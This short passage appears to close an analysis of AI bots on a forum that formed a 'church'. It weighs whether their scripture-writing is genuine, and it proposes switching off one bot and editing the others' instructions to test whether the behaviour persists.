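The bots fail every test because of how the forum was built, so more hostile threads would not have changed the result. The church has passed none so far, but it could, because its members had memory, tools and some choice over whom they interacted with. A practical first step would be to switch off Memeothy, remove any mention of the church from the other prophets' instructions, and check whether they still wrote scripture a month later.
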